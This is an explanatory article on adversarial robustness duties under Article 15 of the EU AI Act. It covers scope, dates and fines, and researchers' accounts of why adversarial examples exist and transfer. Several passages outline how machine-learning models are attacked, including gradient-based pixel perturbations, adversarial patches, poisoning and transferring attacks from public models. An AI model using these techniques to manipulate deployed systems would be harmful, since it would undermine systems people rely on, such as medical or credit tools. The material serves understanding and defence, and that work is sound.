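# Adversarial robustness under Article 15 of the EU AI Act

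## What Article 15 requires and which systems it covers

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets product requirements for high-risk systems. Most other systems face only transparency duties or no duties. Article 15 is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, and it requires their makers to build them to be accurate, robust and secure. The threats it lists include adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

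Machine-learning researchers knew that models could be manipulated through their inputs long before lawmakers did. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that pixel changes a person would hardly notice could change a model's answer about an image. Later work found the same weakness in many kinds of models and data. Researchers use "adversarial robustness" to mean how well a model keeps its performance on inputs chosen by an attacker.

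### The five paragraphs

Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk AI systems so that they reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's help desk for the Act reproduces the full wording on its page *Article 15*. The Act attaches no number to "appropriate", and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that it also leaves "consistent" and "lifecycle" undefined. Even without a definition, the reference to the lifecycle means that passing tests on the day of sale does not make a system permanently compliant.

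Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with bodies such as metrology institutes. It places no duty on providers. The paragraph mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics" but does not expressly mention cybersecurity. That is a little odd, since the Act treats resistance to adversarial examples as part of cybersecurity, and it is the hardest of these properties to measure.

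Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A declared accuracy of 95% describes ordinary inputs and does not show how accurate the system is on inputs that an attacker has altered.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within the system or its surroundings, especially where people or other systems interact with it. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, and these can include redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A separate rule covers systems that continue to learn after their release. Biased outputs from these systems can influence the data they later learn from and so reinforce the bias, and providers must eliminate or reduce that risk as far as possible. Nolte and colleagues give film recommendations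 as an example of such a loop, because the recommendations shape viewers' tastes, which then shape later recommendations.

Attacks come in paragraph 5. High-risk AI systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and the technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. The paragraph then lists weaknesses peculiar to AI:

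- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates a pre-trained component that the developer goes on to use;
- adversarial examples, for which the Act also uses the term "model evasion";
- confidentiality attacks, such as attempts to extract private training data;
- model flaws.

A provider must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. Because the list goes beyond prevention, a provider who cannot make the model itself resistant may still be able to offer measures to detect or respond to attacks, such as a filter for suspicious inputs or a procedure for withdrawing a compromised version.

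Companies already have their own reasons to sell products that work. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission acknowledged this for accuracy and robustness in its 2021 impact assessment, but argued that legal requirements would force substandard operators to improve. The case for a law seems stronger for attacks, because buyers can notice poor accuracy in daily use, but a weakness to adversarial examples stays invisible until somebody exploits it.

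### Providers and deployers

Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for complying with Article 15. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers established inside or outside the EU, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act (2026).

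A deployer uses the system under its own authority. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, quotes the Commission's test, under which a deployer assumes "responsibility over the decision to deploy the system" and over how it is used, but need not have technical control. A hospital that buys software for reading X-rays is a deployer, and the software company is the provider. The deployer has other duties, but it does not have to prove that the model resists attack.

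The hospital becomes the provider, and so responsible for meeting Article 15, if it rebrands the software, substantially modifies it, or uses a tool that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. The original company must then help it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, defined this help as technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing and validation. Such access may be the only way for a new provider to test adversarial robustness seriously. The original company does not have to help if it clearly specified beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

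### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 provides two routes to high-risk classification, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, describe both.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I, which includes laws on medical devices, toys and lifts, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also be required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. For example, software that looks for fractures on X-rays is itself a medical device, so it is high-risk if its risk class under the medical-device rules requires an independent assessor.

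The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software used only for user assistance, convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, lift software that shortens waiting times would normally not be a safety component, but software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would be.

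Article 6(2) instead classifies systems as high-risk by their use. Annex III lists sensitive areas, including recruitment, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement, migration and biometrics, with particular uses under each. Remote biometric identification is one of these uses, so face recognition can be high-risk in one setting and not in another. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of worked examples, a system that compares faces from a stadium's security cameras with a database after an incident is high-risk. A face-recognition gate that checks for banned visitors at the entrance of the same stadium is not, because visitors step in front of it themselves, so the identification is not remote.

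Identity verification systems are also outside point 1(a) of Annex III, which excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone "is the person he or she claims to be" (as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*). The Commission's examples include unlocking a smartphone and logging in to a bank account. These are obvious targets for an impostor, but point 1(a) does not bring them under Article 15. Other EU rules on product security may cover them.

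Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use from high-risk classification. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and must meet one of several conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment and register the system. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes.

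### Why the altered road sign falls outside

Article 15 does not directly govern the best-known adversarial example, in which a model in a car misreads a road sign with a few stickers on it.

A car's sign-reading system can count as high-risk under Article 6(1) without having to meet Article 15. Cars need official approval, called type approval, before they go on sale. The two main regulations, (EU) 2018/858 and (EU) 2019/2144, are points 18 and 19 in Section B of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*. For high-risk AI systems in Section B products, Article 2(2) in its current form provides that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, can also apply once the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

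The high-risk requirements influence the sectoral laws indirectly. Articles 102 to 109 amend those laws so that the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new technical rules. DATUREX's *Art. 104 AI Act* reproduces the clause for motorcycles, and Articles 107 and 109 contain the equivalent clauses for cars. According to a recital of the European Union's Omnibus, the sectoral acts will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". The new Article 60a lets member states permit road trials that check such systems against those articles.

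Whether Article 15 applies depends on where the model is used. Annex III also covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, according to a summary by the software company Hopsworks. If a traffic authority used AI as a safety component to control signals at a junction, Article 15 would apply to that system, while the cars at the junction would remain under type-approval law.

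The Omnibus also changed Annex I itself, moving machinery from Section A to Section B. Industrial robots now have the same status as cars, so Article 15 covers fewer products, although its wording is unchanged. Nolte and colleagues wrote before this change and list machinery among the products that Article 15 covers. The Commission must add matching health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission must adopt acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where sectoral law already gives equivalent or better protection. Those acts may limit the application of several of the Act's articles, including Article 15.

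### Dates, existing systems and fines

As of late 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind any provider. The original Act would have applied the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The Omnibus postponed them, because standards and national authorities were late:

| Route | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Annex III (uses) | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (products) | 2 August 2028 |

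These dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the legislator did not tie them to when standards are published, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to a recital, this rule concerns the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold a single unit before the date may keep selling further units of the unchanged design. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could thus remain on sale for years without having to meet Article 15. This gives providers a reason not to update old models as attacks improve, because a provider who rebuilds a model to resist them risks making a significant change and triggering the full set of obligations. The recital contains no test for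 telling a security fix from a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Member states set the penalties within ceilings in Article 99. For most duties of providers and deployers, the ceiling is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the consolidated text. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises. The Omnibus extended the lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the SME category, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million faces a ceiling of €3 million.

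### Classifiers, test sets, losses and gradients

The Act regulates AI systems, while most research on adversarial examples concerns the model inside the system. Much of that research uses classifiers, the simplest kind of model. A classifier takes an input, such as an X-ray, and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the answer. For one image, the model might give "fracture" 0.90 and "no fracture" 0.10. The scores depend on the model's parameters, often many millions of numbers adjusted during training. To measure how well the model works, its developers run it on a test set of examples with known answers that they kept out of training. If it gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, its clean accuracy is 95%. It may be less accurate on images that differ from those in the test set, such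 as images from a new X-ray machine.

Training needs a finer measure than right or wrong. This measure is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A common choice is L = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. If the bone is broken, a score of 0.90 for "fracture" gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.10 gives about 2.30. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if one number changed slightly. During training, the computer repeatedly calculates the gradient with respect to the parameters and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

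An attacker can use the same calculation but keep the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the loss has a slope of 0.02 for each of 10,000 pixels, positive for some and negative for others. Changing one pixel by 0.01 changes the loss by only 0.0002, but changing all 10,000 by 0.01, each in the direction that increases the loss, raises it by about 2 and lowers the probability of "fracture" from 0.90 to roughly 0.12. Each pixel changes by at most three levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The estimate is rough because the slopes change as the image changes, so stronger attacks recompute the gradient after every small step.

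## What counts as an adversarial example

Almost any definition of an adversarial example would include an X-ray on which an attacker has shifted each pixel by three brightness levels. Definitions differ on whether they include inputs that look nothing like normal ones and inputs that nobody altered. A provider who adopts a narrow definition will test for fewer attacks.

### Three definitions

Article 15(5), as worded on the European Commission's help-desk page, describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Somebody must have designed the input, and the model must get it wrong. The Act sets no limit on how far the input may differ from a normal one.

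The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18282, to support this paragraph. Entry 3.2.2 of the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines an adversarial example more narrowly, as one that includes "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" and results in "significantly different and unwanted behaviour" of the AI system. A separate entry defines model evasion as an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. The draft's scope clause repeats the Act's wording, so the standard also covers attacks that make large changes, although its definition of an adversarial example excludes them.

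Researchers usually define adversarial examples with a formula. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives it for images. If x is an input whose correct class is c, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example when the model's answer for x′ is not c and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. Two common distances are L∞, the largest change to any single number in the input, and L2, the straight-line distance, which combines all the changes. For CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is an L∞ distance of 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale.

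The formula does not require an attacker, so camera noise that happened to change the model's answer would satisfy it. Descriptions in words usually imply an attacker. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2026 theory paper, refers to a "well-crafted, small perturbation".

| Definition | Limit on the change | Intent | What must go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
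| Article 15(5) | None | Required | The model makes a mistake |
| prEN 18282, entry 3.2.2 | "Small", without a number | Not mentioned | The system behaves in a significantly different and unwanted way |
| Mathematical | ε | Not required | The model's answer is not the correct class |

Of the three definitions, the Act's covers the widest range of attacks, because the attacker does not have to start from a normal input or keep the change small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and for 98.35% of them it assigned a probability above 0.5 to some digit. An attacker who submitted such an image to get a particular answer would be using an adversarial example in the Act's sense, even though the image does not resemble any real digit. In *A New Type of Adversarial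 Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the term to inputs that differ greatly from the original but get the same answer. Under the Act, these would count only if that answer was wrong for the changed input.

### How small changes add up

The attack on the X-ray described earlier worked because thousands of tiny changes added up. The direction of each change matters greatly, as can be seen in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and it reports a fracture when the score is above zero. An attacker changes every input by 0.01 in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, for a total of 1.0. An image with a score of 0.6 drops to −0.4, and the model no longer reports a fracture.

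If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, roughly half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The typical shift is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, which leaves the score very close to 0.6. Choosing each direction deliberately makes the total shift 100 times as large. This factor grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so with a million inputs it would be 1,000.

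In the general formula from Goodfellow and colleagues, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The formula is exact for a linear model because its slopes are the same everywhere. They tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

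Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial changes did in the experiments reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the model still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes that were typically about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

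### Why adversarial examples exist

The arithmetic explains how an attack can work on a linear model, but researchers still disagree about why modern networks, which are not linear, are vulnerable. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples occupy tiny "pockets" among the possible inputs. These examples would be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image. They did not test this explanation.

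Goodfellow and colleagues responded with a simpler explanation, that networks behave too much like linear models. They moved an image step by step in the direction of an attack and found that the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which is inconsistent with adversarial examples occupying only tiny pockets. A one-step attack based on the linear assumption made a network misclassify 89.4% of digits.

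Later evidence counts against a literal version of this account. Many networks are piecewise linear, made up of a large number of linear pieces joined together. The linear account assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that an attack direction crosses more pieces than a random one. Small effects could still add up if neighbouring pieces had similar slopes, so the arithmetic may still hold even though the assumption is wrong.

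Linearity also does not explain why a model responds so strongly to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it does so because those patterns help it get the right answer. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst permitted change. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use features that are useful but not robust.

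To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When they chose the new classes at random, the model got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing.

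A little visible information might have leaked into the random labels, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a stricter version in which a fixed rule gave each original class a wrong label. If the rule labels every dog as a cat, anything the new model learns from visible dog features will mislead it on normal photographs. The model still classified 43.7% of normal photographs correctly. This is strong evidence that the tiny changes contain patterns that predict the class. It does not prove that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a researcher who built some that do not.

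If a pattern really predicts the class, it is debatable whether a model that relies on it has made a mistake. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether such features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. The question seems easier to answer for Article 15. A system that misses a broken bone because someone altered the X-ray has made a mistake, however well the pattern it relied on works on unaltered images.

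Work from 2025 and 2026 has added evidence but has not settled the dispute. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained face-recognition models to rely on non-robust features. The models stayed accurate, as Ilyas and colleagues' account would predict, and became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also leaked less about the faces in their training data. An attack that reconstructs those faces succeeded 6.5% of the time against one model, down from 84%. This is awkward for providers because Article 15(5) lists both confidentiality attacks and adversarial examples, and in this experiment improving protection against the first weakened protection against the second.

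Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Few features are normally active at once, so they interfere little. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, and the interference adds up much as the 10,000 small changes did in the linear example.

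Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, makes models vulnerable to adversarial examples. In toy models that represented 100 features with 20 units, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly. Versions trained to resist attacks appeared to have less of it, and images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer they examined. The evidence for real networks is weaker because nobody can yet reduce superposition in them directly to see whether they become more robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this and say that there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples.

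Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each class, they consider every possible image that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers, and in an ordinary network the set for one class extends in about 3,060 independent directions. By the same measure, natural photographs of one class vary in only about 10. The network's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space that almost any picture lies close to it, and most images in the region look like noise to a person.

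Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions in this sense tended to resist attacks better. Even the most robust ones had about 250 directions. This correlation does not show that the regions cause the vulnerability, or that shrinking them would make a network robust.

### Why adversarial examples transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one model often causes errors in another, which researchers call transfer. An attacker can therefore develop an example using their own model and try it on a system whose parameters they have never seen.

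Szegedy and colleagues split a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained networks of the same design on each half. Adversarial examples made for one network caused an error rate of 5.9% in the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they increased the typical change from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. The networks therefore shared weaknesses despite having no training images in common, but a small change that always fooled one often failed to fool the other.

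Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that harms one tends to harm others. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the deep network was compared with a much less linear type of network, the figure was 54.3%.

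Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared non-robust features. They trained five model designs on the seemingly mislabelled images, and the designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by transferred examples. The two explanations are compatible, since models that use the same features may well respond to changes in the same directions.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples transfer better when the attacker makes them on a model trained to resist attacks. The suggested reason is that such models rely on the meaningful parts of an image, which other models also use. If so, shared fragile features cannot fully explain why adversarial examples transfer, and an attacker can use a model that is hard to attack to help fool a different one.

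How well an attack transfers from one model to another depends on the pair of models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer is strongly associated with shared pretraining, where both models started from the same general-purpose model. A provider who builds on a publicly available model should therefore assume that attackers can download it and use it to develop attacks.

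*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested eight models on adversarial examples made for one another, using physical inputs. No model had a transfer rate of zero, but the rate for one pair was only 0.6%. The rate counts every error on the altered inputs, including any the model would have made without an attack, so true transfer may be lower.

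### Four hard cases

An attacker holds a brightly printed patch in front of a camera, and the model no longer recognises them. The patch is an adversarial example under the Act because someone designed it to cause a mistake. Under the mathematical definition, the answer depends on how distance is measured. If the patch covers 400 of an image's 10,000 pixels and changes some from black to white, it far exceeds an L∞ budget of 8/255. A tester who instead counts changed pixels might find it within budget, since it affects only 4% of them. The patch does not fit the draft standard's phrase "small perturbation" well, but it meets the standard's definition of model evasion.

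Someone tries 1,000 ordinary, unaltered photographs of themselves and submits the one that the model gets wrong. Nobody designed the photograph, so it fits the Act's description of adversarial examples only if "designed" can include selection. The general rule at the start of Article 15(5) still addresses this case, because the person is trying to alter the system's output by exploiting a weakness. A note in the draft standard says that attacks rely on "carefully crafting or selecting" adversarial examples, which favours including the photograph, but the definition above that note still requires a small perturbation.

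The formula allows a change of zero, so any photograph that the model misclassifies satisfies it, even if nobody selected the photograph. If such a photograph reaches the system by chance, the failure is an ordinary error and falls under the Act's rules on accuracy and robustness. Szegedy and colleagues excluded these cases by starting from images that the model classified correctly.

Suppose a loan applicant pays off a credit card to raise their score. If this makes them more likely to repay the loan, the higher score is correct. Now suppose they instead open a savings account with €1 in it because they have heard that having one raises the score. Everything on the form is true, but the account is almost no evidence of whether they will repay, so their score is now too high. This comes close to an input designed to cause a mistake, though it is a separate question whether someone using the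 bank's own form is an "unauthorised third party".

The mathematical definition of an adversarial example assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes. This is reasonable when a few pixels change in a picture of a dog. The assumption works less well for credit scoring, because paying off a debt can change the correct score, and a tester would have to work it out again for the changed application.

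Another applicant earns €2,500 a month but claims to earn €4,000. The bank gets a wrong result, as the applicant intended, but the model may have scored the data correctly. An honest person who earned €4,000 might deserve that score. The Act refers to a mistake by the model, which suggests that this is ordinary fraud, better addressed by checking a payslip than by making the model robust. A broader reading would count it as an adversarial example because the output is wrong about this applicant. The courts have no occasion to choose between these readings until the duty applies.

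A useful test is whether the model would also be wrong about an honest applicant with the same data. It might be right about an honest applicant with the invented salary, but it would be wrong about one with the €1 savings account. The test also identifies lies that exploit the model. For example, an applicant might discover that changing their job title from "waiter" to "restaurant manager" barely affects the score, while misspelling the title turns a refusal into an approval. An honest waiter who made the same typing error would also get the loan, so the fault lies in the model. An applicant who misspells the title on purpose is therefore using an adversarial example.

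## Deliberate attacks and unintended disturbances

A waiter might misspell his job title on a loan application and get the loan because of the misspelling. If he did it by accident, the case falls under Article 15(4), which covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. If he did it on purpose to exploit the model, it can instead fall under Article 15(5), which covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

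Researchers similarly distinguish adversarial robustness from "natural robustness", which is how well a model maintains its performance under unintended disturbances such as noise, weather or a new scanner. They treat both as robustness, whereas the Act puts resistance to attackers mainly under cybersecurity.

### How attacks moved from robustness to cybersecurity

Nolte and colleagues base this reading first on the Act's wording. Paragraph 4 concerns problems that "may occur" in a system or its environment, which suggests accidents. Paragraph 5 concerns "attempts", which require someone to make them. Both paragraphs are meant to ensure that a system performs consistently, but they address different causes of problems. The list of attacks in paragraph 5 supports this reading because it includes adversarial examples.

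The drafting history also supports this reading. The Act grew out of ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the Commission had appointed. Their principle of "technical robustness and safety" included resistance to attacks and did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI still listed attacks under "robustness and accuracy". Its 2021 proposal for the Act was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it assigned attacks to cybersecurity. The drafters could have left attacks under robustness, so the move looks deliberate.

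Recital 27, by contrast, includes resilience "against attempts to alter the use or performance of the AI system" under technical robustness, in nearly the same words that Article 15(5) uses for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues consider this a remnant of the 2019 guidelines, to which the recital refers. They are probably right, and recitals are not strictly binding, but the Act still uses "robustness" in two senses.

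The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 causes more difficulty because it defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt network and information systems or harm people, whether or not anyone intends it. A flood in a server room would therefore be a cyber threat under that Act, but a matter of robustness under the AI Act. Article 42(2) of the AI Act presumes that a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Nolte and colleagues take this presumption as a sign that the wider definition also applies to the AI Act, which would contradict Article 15's division between robustness and cybersecurity.

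The conflict seems smaller in practice than in concept, because the presumption applies only as far as the certificate covers the requirements. Under either definition, a certificate for good backups and access controls would not show how a model handles adversarial examples.

### What depends on the label

The two paragraphs differ in the level of resilience they require and in the kinds of measures they call for. Paragraph 4 requires technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Training staff to question a strange result is an organisational measure, so it clearly counts towards robustness, but a provider cannot be sure that it counts towards cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues note that Article 26(1) partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to take both kinds of measures to ensure they follow the system's instructions for use.

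The label matters more for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity, but Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty of robustness. The provider must protect the model against attackers, but no equivalent of Article 15(4) applies if the model performs worse on an unfamiliar dialect. Once the model becomes part of a high-risk system, that system must meet both the robustness and cybersecurity requirements.

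### Measuring natural robustness

To call a model "robust" in a meaningful way, a tester has to specify what should stay stable and under which disturbances. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" in *Lost in Vagueness*. The usual test compares a model's accuracy on clean data with its accuracy on disturbed data. If a model gets 95% of clear X-rays right and 85% of blurred ones, its accuracy drops by 10 percentage points.

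The choice of metric can hide a serious failure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture. On clear images, the model finds 90 of the fractures and correctly clears 880 of the 900 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 97%. On blurred images, it finds only 60 fractures but clears 890 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 95%. Accuracy drops by two percentage points, while the share of fractures found drops from 90% to 60%. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may appear more robust under some metrics than others, and raise the possibility of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the metric that makes its model look more robust.

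For images, the best-known test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity, to a standard set of photographs. For each kind, they added up a model's error rates over the five levels and divided the total by the total for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The model's score is the average of the 15 ratios multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower scores are better.

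ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, scored 76.7. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's errors on clean images to measure only the drop in accuracy, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. It made fewer mistakes on corrupted images because it made fewer mistakes in general. Reporting only the drop can therefore make a poor model look as robust as a good one, so a fair report needs accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

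Scores have improved a great deal since then. Siméoni and colleagues (2025) reported a score of about 20 for *DINOv3*, a large image model from Meta. They trained it on about 1.7 billion images, many from the web, and a collection that large presumably includes plenty of fog, snow and blur. The score may partly reflect training on these conditions, which is not a problem if the model will be used in the same conditions.

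Artificial corruptions are easy to produce but may not resemble the changes a product will encounter in use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a real change in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems and measured how often it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it. It scored 0.931 on images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third, while guessing would score 0.5. Networks could also identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from one of the two training hospitals, so recognising the hospital helped to predict pneumonia there but not elsewhere.

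The gap was even larger in *WILDS* (2021), in which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a tumour detector on microscope images of tissue from three hospitals. The detector correctly classified 93.2% of further images from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of those from a new hospital.

A model that does well on corruption tests may still do poorly in a new hospital. Taori and colleagues compared 204 image models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to naturally occurring ones. Training on larger and more varied data helped most. Tamponi and colleagues argue that testers should choose disturbances to suit the use. For a system that reads CT scans, these could include differences in scanner model, patient size and radiation dose. A system that reads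 text might need tests with typing errors.

Article 15(1) also requires consistent performance over time. Researchers often measure this by variance, which is low if monthly accuracy stays near its average. By that measure, a model that stays at 70% accuracy is more consistent than one that fluctuates between 90% and 95%, so variance is useful only alongside accuracy.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

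Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that both kinds of failure have a common source. If the boundary between two answers is flat and lies at distance d from an image, adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel pushes a share Φ(−d/σ) of the noisy copies across it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 1% of the copies cross, d is about 2.33σ. The error rate under noise can therefore be used to calculate how far an attacker has to move the image to change the answer. Ford and colleagues found that image networks roughly followed this relation.

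The formula also shows that a better result on a noise test may add little protection against attacks. Reducing the error rate under noise tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, increases the distance to the decision boundary from 2.33σ to 3.09σ, so an attacker has to change the image only about a third more.

The experiments partly supported the idea of a shared source. Training on adversarial examples also made models more resistant to noise and to many kinds of blur. Several defences that attackers had already broken did not improve results under noise. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one broken defence gave substantial protection against common disturbances, so resistance to such disturbances does not rule out a successful attack.

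Making a model more resistant to attack can also make it less robust to natural disturbances. On the most severe change of contrast, Ford and colleagues' ordinary model was about 85% accurate, while their model trained on adversarial examples was about 55% accurate. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this happens because adversarial training makes a model rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns of light and dark. This helps against noise, which mostly disturbs fine detail, but hurts when fog or low contrast alters the coarse patterns.

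These experiments are old and used small photographs, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models. But they show that a provider cannot assume a test under Article 15(4) also covers Article 15(5), or the reverse.

### The same glare from the sun and from a lamp

Suppose an AI system uses camera images to control the traffic signals at a junction. One evening, glare from the low sun makes the model overlook a queue of cars. The next evening, somebody by the road uses a lamp to produce exactly the same image. The model necessarily makes the same mistake because it receives only the pixels.

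The sun is part of the environment, so Article 15(4) applies. The lamp falls under Article 15(5) if the person holding it is trying to change the signals. Article 15(4) also applies if the lamp is a floodlight that a builder carelessly left pointing at the camera. If a maintenance technician shines the lamp at the camera, it is less clear which paragraph applies, because the act is deliberate but the technician may not be an unauthorised third party. The provider may never learn which of these happened.

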